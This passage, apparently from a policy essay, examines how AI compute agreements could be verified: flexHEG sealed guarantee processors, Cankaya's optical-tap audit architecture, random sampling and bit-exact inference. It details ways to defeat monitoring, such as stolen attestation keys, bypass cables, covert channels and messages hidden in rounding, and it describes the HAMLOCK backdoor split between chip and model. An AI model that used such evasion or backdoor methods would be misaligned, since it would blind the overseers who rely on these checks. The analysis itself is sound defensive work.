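The countermeasure is to make the monitor report on a fixed schedule and to treat a missing report as a failed check. Each report already answers a random challenge, and numbering the reports as well would make any gap obvious. A failed check should have a consequence that does not depend on the company's cooperation. For example, a key server could withhold the key to the model's weights, and expiring licences could stop chips that are already running.

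Reports can go missing even when no one is cheating. If each of the 10,000 chips sent an hourly report and 99.9% arrived, about ten would be lost every hour. A regulator that treated each loss as proof of cheating would soon lose credibility, so it needs a limit on how many missing reports it will tolerate.

The regulator can set that limit from the earlier calculation. At 10^15 operations a second, reaching 10^24 operations takes 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 278,000 chip-hours. The company could spread these over 100 chips for 116 days, or use all 10,000 chips for about 28 hours. A rule that tolerated a two-day outage would therefore leave enough time for a forbidden run. The regulator should add up all the missing chip-hours instead of looking only for long gaps. If 99.9% of reports arrived, the gaps over a year would total about 88,000 chip-hours, less than a third of what the run needs.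 At 99%, they would total about 877,000, enough for three runs.

Once the missing hours pass the limit, the regulator needs a way to find out what happened. Barnett describes two fallbacks for states that do not trust each other's chip monitoring. They could give each other full visibility of the work on their chips, or switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. Full visibility exposes secrets, and switching the chips off gives up their economic benefit, so a state might tolerate suspicious gaps for longer than it should.

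Coercion is also harder to conceal when the regulator treats a missing report as a failed check. The company's government wants the regulator to stay satisfied, so it cannot just block the alarms. It has to keep plausible reports coming, which requires an extracted key, a substitute machine, unmonitored work or a signer it has coerced.

### Who can cause which failure

The danger depends on who is giving the orders. A rogue employee may have brief physical access or an administrator's password, but has to hide from colleagues. A company under a court order controls its own buildings and software, but its chip vendor may be beyond the court's reach. A state that controls both the company and the vendor can combine their powers.

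| Failure | Rogue employee | Company under court order | State that controls operator and vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access exposes a key | Yes, with access to the motherboard | Yes | Yes |
| A report comes from another machine | Possibly, with control of the network | Yes | Yes |
| Unmonitored work runs beside monitored work | On a small scale, until someone notices | Yes | Yes |
| A compelled signer approves altered software | No, unless the employee can misuse a signing key | For software the company signs | Yes, including false certificates for chips |
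| Reports go missing | Briefly | Yes | Yes |

The greatest danger from an employee is key theft. According to Schneier on Security, the TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes WireTap's developers as saying that a stolen attestation key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". One technician could sell a key and never touch the server again. Secretly training a model would be much harder for an employee, because it needs many chips for a long time. Requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server would address key theft, and ordinary accounting of who uses the chips would address much of the risk of secret training.

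Neither precaution works against a court order, since management can tell both people to cooperate and can rewrite the accounts. The number of people involved still offers some protection, because a run that lasted months would probably need engineers, lawyers and data-centre staff to keep the secret, and any of them might talk. The regulator's strongest technical protection is its own list of approved hashes combined with a chip vendor that the court cannot compel. Even that fails if the order also covers extracting keys from the company's own chips.

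A state that controls both the operator and the vendor could exploit all five failures at once. Gloria Z argues that a treaty probably cannot rely only on vendors based in the country under inspection. Treaty members could require signatures from security chips made in two rival countries, so that neither government could certify a false report alone. But the inspected state would still have both kinds of chip in its own buildings, where it could try to extract their keys.

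## Can monitoring hold without trusting the host's chips?

A state that controls both an AI company and its chip vendor can extract keys from the company's chips, or have the vendor certify false ones, so a rival state has little reason to believe what those chips report. Researchers have proposed two ways to keep monitoring useful. One is to seal each accelerator in an enclosure with a small processor that checks its work. The other is to record the traffic in and out of the servers and have each state check the records on its own computers, so that neither has to trust a chip the other could have altered.

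### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the sealed design, known as flexHEG. A guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and the accelerator's memory to protect them from anyone who opens the server.

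Suppose a state has agreed not to train any model with more than a set number of operations. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, and each one alone appears to be doing ordinary multiplication. Under flexHEG, the operator first declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor encrypts its accelerator's outgoing data and gives the key only to guarantee processors on the declared list, so an undeclared accelerator cannot join the run. The guarantee processors can then jointly sign a statement that the total number of operations stayed under the limit, without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model.

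NVIDIA's Sentry does not inspect the traffic between accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that encrypting everything on an H100's fast direct links to other accelerators would take about 3% as much computing as the chip provides.

The accelerator might still misreport its calculations, so the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. It could therefore be much smaller than the accelerator, and its designers could publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Inspectors could then compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result.

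The network card may be the most practical place for a guarantee processor, because it already carries data between servers and a card from another manufacturer can replace it. Building the processor into the accelerator would be more secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

### Verifying the past and binding the future

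A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what has already happened. Suppose the guarantee processors report that the state stayed within the limit last year, and inspectors then visit to check the seals. The report is credible if the seals are intact, but the inspectors know not to rely on it if many are broken. They find out about the tampering late, but a state that wants to appear compliant would not want to risk them finding broken seals.

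A promise about next year is harder to secure, because the state might later decide to break it openly. It could cut open the enclosures, disconnect the guarantee processors and start a forbidden run the same day. Inspectors would see from the broken seals that someone had opened the enclosures, but the seals would not stop the run. To make the promise binding, the enclosure has to be tamper-responsive and disable the accelerator before anyone reaches the guarantee processor.

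Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to detect tampering and disable the chip. A fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls would change its electrical properties if someone cut or drilled it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden temperature changes, and a battery would keep them running when the power was off. If the sensors detected an intruder, charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the accelerator. Designers could add these capacitors to existing products. Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, would require a new chip design. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and stop working if the wrong ones connected. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy its circuits.

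The response also has to be fast. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack that lowered the voltage of an older programmable chip too quickly for the chip's own monitor to react and erase the memory.

An enemy who could remotely set off a destructive tamper response could wipe out a data centre, so Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper detection separate from the guarantee processor and out of reach of any remote command. Even then, a false alarm could destroy an expensive accelerator. Heat is another problem, because one chip can give off up to 1,200 watts and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the enclosure. Repairs are difficult because a technician who replaces a failed part could also tamper with the rest.

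Similar enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In April 2025, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM product. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. They expect that tampering with a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be difficult to hide. That seems right, but even a hundred accelerators could complete a forbidden run within months, so the enclosures would have to expose small-scale tampering too.

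### AMD's tamper-resistant chips

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced Versal TR, a family of chips with some of this protection built in. AMD bonds a second chip, whose sensors detect physical attacks, to the back of the main one, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The main chip will not start if someone has removed or tampered with the second one.

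The back of the chip needs protection because manufacturers usually mount high-performance chips face down, as TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker who thins the exposed back can watch the transistors switch or disturb them with a laser. AMD had excluded such attacks from the threat model for its older programmable chips. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* suggested tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures for customers at high risk.

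AMD warns that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and that the protection covers only specified kinds of physical attack. Independent testing will have to wait for samples, which AMD expects to supply in the second half of 2027, with production starting in the first half of 2028.

The new chips are also not designed for training large models. They perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of an H100's rate, and AMD is marketing them for uses such as defence, finance and data-centre networking. One of them might make a good guarantee processor, but its sensors would protect only that chip, not the accelerator next to it. TechRadar adds that nothing changes for AMD's server processors, whose TEEs still offer no assurance against physical attack.

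### One request through Cankaya's architecture

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Naci Cankaya argues that researchers should put much less effort into building processors that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya proposes instead to record everything that crosses the boundary around a group of servers and check random samples afterwards.

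Suppose two states have agreed that their companies will run only approved models and will not use them for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns. A customer asks a company's model to summarise a contract. The model runs on a pod of a few hundred accelerators, and the pod has only one link to the outside. The recording works like this:

1. The request arrives as light in an optical fibre. A splitter sends some of the light to a network tap supplied by the inspecting state, and the rest continues to the pod. The tap also receives a copy of the model's answer on its way out.
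2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets. Its circuits are fixed and cannot interpret the contents, so it has no information about where the request begins or ends.
3. The tap sends out only the hashes. The operator's equipment converts this light into an electrical signal and back again, and sends it on in batches or at random times. This removes anything the tap might have hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspecting state's device, which can check that the operator has not changed the hashes.
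4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. It keeps the readable traffic, along with an index of which hashes belong to which request.

The inspecting state now has a list of hashes but has learned nothing about the contract. It can audit them at any later time:

5. It chooses some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated room in the operator's data centre.
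6. The operator supplies the traffic behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the model's weights and the software versions.
7. The room contains at least three sets of computers, from the operator, the inspecting state and a third party. Each set checks that the traffic matches the hashes and reassembles the request.
8. Each set runs the model on the request again and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then checks that the model was approved and the use was allowed.
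9. The computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, a short result goes to both states, with no details of the request unless there is a problem.

The operator fails the check if it cannot produce traffic that matches a hash. An investigation follows if the computers cannot reproduce an answer, or if the three sets of computers disagree. When they disagree, no result leaves the room.

The hashes commit the operator in advance, as in Rowstron's scheme, so it cannot invent a harmless request after the fact. The link also needs an active warden, a device that strips out messages the operator might try to hide in the headers or timing of the packets. The inspecting state can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater has to evade future analysis as well as today's.

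Running the model again takes powerful accelerators, which no state can fully verify. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted computer direct an untrusted accelerator. The small computer sends the accelerator the request but not the recorded answer, then compares the accelerator's answer with the recorded one. A sabotaged accelerator therefore could not simply copy the recorded answer.

### Why glass is easier to inspect than silicon

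Both states have to trust the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment. In the simplest kind of splitter, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that light passes from one into the other. An inspector can examine the joint under a microscope. If that is not enough, either state could remove a splitter at short notice and take it apart in a laboratory. The inspector only has to confirm that it contains no electronics, because a piece of glass cannot run a program or be triggered by a secret signal.

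A chip can do both and is much harder to check. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the impurities added to its silicon during manufacture. The change added no components and left the layout the same, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

Nuclear arms control has long faced this problem. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a warhead, but the owner cannot share the radiation measurements because they contain secrets. Engineers have built information barriers, which analyse the measurements and show the inspector only a conclusion that reveals no secrets. One system, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware and gives a go or no-go answer. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware to perform a single operation on a radiation spectrum. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have not produced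 electronics that both sides trust, beyond extremely minimal chips. One review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

This is a serious problem for flexHEG, because a guarantee processor that encrypts traffic and repeats an accelerator's calculations would be far more complex than those chips. The arms-control record gives little reason to expect that such a processor could be trusted within a few years, though it does not prove that it never could be.

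An attacker can also hide sabotage by splitting it between an AI chip and the model it runs. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) built such a backdoor for an image classifier. The attacker changes the weights of up to three neurons so that the neurons produce unusually high values when a picture contains a trigger, such as a small red square. The model on its own still classifies the picture correctly, but a tiny circuit in the chip detects the high values by checking a few bits, and a second circuit then changes the model's answer to one the attacker has chosen.

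Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the simplest version of HAMLOCK succeeded every time on four sets of test images. Without the sabotaged chip, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of the trigger images, and two standard tools for finding backdoored models detected nothing. The circuits would add at most about 0.1% to the chip's area, which is within normal manufacturing variation.

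HAMLOCK is good evidence that testing a model and its chip separately can miss a backdoor, but weaker evidence about the accelerators in AI data centres. Amgain and colleagues studied image classifiers on custom chips, excluded commercial graphics processors, and assumed the attacker could alter both the chip's design and the model's weights. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects the attack to work on language models too, and that monitoring a model's internal behaviour while it runs could help detect it.

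Cankaya's audit should catch this sort of sabotage if it samples an affected request, because clean computers from another supplier would give a different answer from the altered chip. The audit works only if the suppliers are independent, since three computers with the same hidden flaw would give the same wrong answer.

Cankaya's architecture still contains many chips. Even the tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. But each state can build its own devices, and neither has to trust the other's results.

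### What random checks can catch

Random checks are useful against a covert adversary, a party willing to cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cheating does not pay for such a party if

p × L > G

where p is the probability of detection, L is the penalty for getting caught and G is the expected gain. If the penalty is ten times the gain, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough. But a state that expects a decisive military advantage, or doubts that anyone would punish it, may cheat even if detection is nearly certain.

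Sampling can make detection likely at a low cost. The calculation is the one that applied to repeating declared jobs. If a fraction f of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks will find at least one false record about 95% of the time. With 300 checks, the probability falls to 26%. The total number of records barely affects these probabilities, so 3,000 checks give practically the same assurance for a large data centre as for a small one.

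Sampling works only for violations that happen often. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 accelerators answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of those would be 17 million. If the operator ran just one forbidden request in a day, 3,000 checks would have about a one in 5.7 million chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a good way to enforce a ban on offering an unapproved model as a service, but it is unlikely to find a single conversation about how to build a weapon.

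The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If the auditors' software missed half of the false records it checked, the 95% in the example would fall to about 78%.

The main limitation of sampling is that it covers only recorded traffic. If the operator runs a second cable around the tap, the data on that cable produces no hashes, so the auditors cannot select it.

An audit also cannot stop a forbidden run. A state that decides to break the agreement openly can expel the inspectors and disconnect the taps. Its rival would notice immediately, but the accelerators would keep working, which a tamper-responsive flexHEG is meant to prevent.

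### Can anyone repeat the calculation exactly?

Cankaya's audit depends on getting the same answer twice, but AI models often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. Accelerators add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and the order affects how the results are rounded. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

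If auditors accept small differences, an operator could hide a message in them, or secretly process extra requests and blame the effects on rounding.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether these differences are random, using two common programs for running language models. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of accelerator, software, number format, batch size (the number of requests processed together) and division of work between chips. Two A100s from different cloud providers also gave identical results. The main exception was some code for compressed models that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Operators would have to avoid such code.

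Batch size is the only relevant condition that changes during normal use, so the operator would need to log one extra number each time the model runs. The auditors would not need the same accelerators as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA accelerators on an ordinary processor, and used it to predict every bit of a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. Auditors can then use rounding as evidence, because a change in the hardware or software usually changes the pattern of errors.

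Other measurements support this explanation. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested software that turns text into lists of numbers for searching, and found that the results changed slightly with batch size and hardware but not between repeated runs. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating with whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Its results were identical on processors and graphics chips, but its speed tests compared the method only with a slower version of itself. Operators would also have to change how they run their models, whereas Cankaya's method mostly requires them to keep better records.

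This reply is convincing for ordinary use of a model, but Cankaya's experiments did not cover training, and the imitation program was not built for speed. Auditors would also have to explain the rest of the traffic on the link, such as staff logins and file transfers. An operating system may divide the same data into packets differently each time, so the operator has to store the traffic or use software that always produces the same packets. Cankaya leaves open how much of the outgoing traffic an operator could realistically explain.

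### Cost and false alarms

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Checking should be fairly cheap because the auditors repeat few requests, but recording may cost more. When a pod answers customers' requests, its fastest traffic stays inside the pod, and mainly text and files cross the tap. But a training run may span a whole cluster, so the operator would have to treat the cluster as one pod or put taps on much faster links. Cankaya's cost estimate also assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the text that customers exchange with the models, but the real figure is not yet known.

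Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated room. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Researchers have proved one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on a single A100. At that rate, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the recorded requests were false. But larger models would take longer, and nobody has yet reproduced an accelerator's exact rounding inside such a proof.

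False alarms could do more political damage than the cost. A check can fail because the operator cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the auditors' software has a bug, and the failure alone does not show which. If one honest record in 10,000 failed for technical reasons, a daily audit of 3,000 records would produce about two false alarms a week. As with missing reports, the two states would have to tolerate some failures without giving cheaters an easy excuse. Cankaya proposes extensive testing beforehand and an agreed procedure for revealing more information step by step until the cause is clear. This is sensible, but the procedure does not exist yet, and the operator may resist revealing more just when the other state is most suspicious.

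### Guards and hidden data centres

Cankaya accepts that the system needs physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to watch the building's perimeter, the taps' cables, and everyone who enters the data centre and handles its equipment. Random inspections would cover the splitters and other simple parts. Tamper-evident seals would help, but Cankaya doubts that they alone will withstand a highly capable state in the foreseeable future.

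The system is designed for distrust, yet it depends on guards, whom a state could bribe or threaten. Cankaya suggests teams of guards from different backgrounds who watch one another. Guarding is also easier than inspecting chips, since a guard only has to notice an extra cable or an unauthorised visitor.

An operator might send data out of the building by routes guards can't see, such as radio, sound or small changes on the power line. Cankaya suggests using filters and jamming to keep such channels below about a kilobit per second, because blocking them completely would be much harder. Like a daily cap on network traffic, this would stop an operator from moving a model's weights but not small amounts of data. A kilobit per second can carry about 125 characters of text each second, enough for a few secret conversations. The isolated room needs much stricter protection, since it contains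 the inspecting state's computers and leaking even a few bits of the operator's secrets could matter. It might hold only three racks, which would make it easier to guard.

An operator could also do forbidden work inside a pod and leave the results there. As an optional safeguard, the inspecting state could fill the pod's memory with random data and then demand random pieces of it. An operator that had kept anything else in that memory could not return every piece in time. Filling the main memory would take tens of minutes, and the disks would take hours.

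None of this works if the inspecting state doesn't know that a data centre exists. Critics of the architecture have raised this problem. Cankaya agrees that it is very important but treats it as outside the design and more political than technical. A solution would have to track chips from the factory onwards. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could verify their approximate location and stop working unless they are near a trusted landmark. That could prevent a state from moving sealed accelerators to a secret site, but it would not reveal accelerators made without the seal.

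### What exists so far

Nobody has built either system as a whole, though some of the parts exist.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures an accelerator's power use | A version that can read and check the accelerator's work |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Products for small cryptographic processors | A version for hot, high-powered accelerators |
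| Splitters and taps | Commercial products, such as the 60 devices that record traffic at Frankfurt's stock exchange | A tap that sends only hashes and resists attack by a state |
| Active warden | A research version on a programmable network switch | A version in fixed circuits |
| Exact repetition | Software tested on a 4-billion-parameter model | Enough speed for routine audits, and tests on training |
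| Memory challenges | Early experiments | A way to tell over the network which server's memory answered |
| Isolated room | Simpler systems from arms control | A working version for AI |

Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working flexHEG. They thought deployment could begin within two to four years if the system fitted easily into existing hardware, but would otherwise have to wait for accelerator makers to build the system in. Cankaya hopes that operators could install the other system within weeks or months once its design is finished, because it uses mostly existing types of product. The current design is a draft, in which Cankaya asks readers how to power the taps securely.
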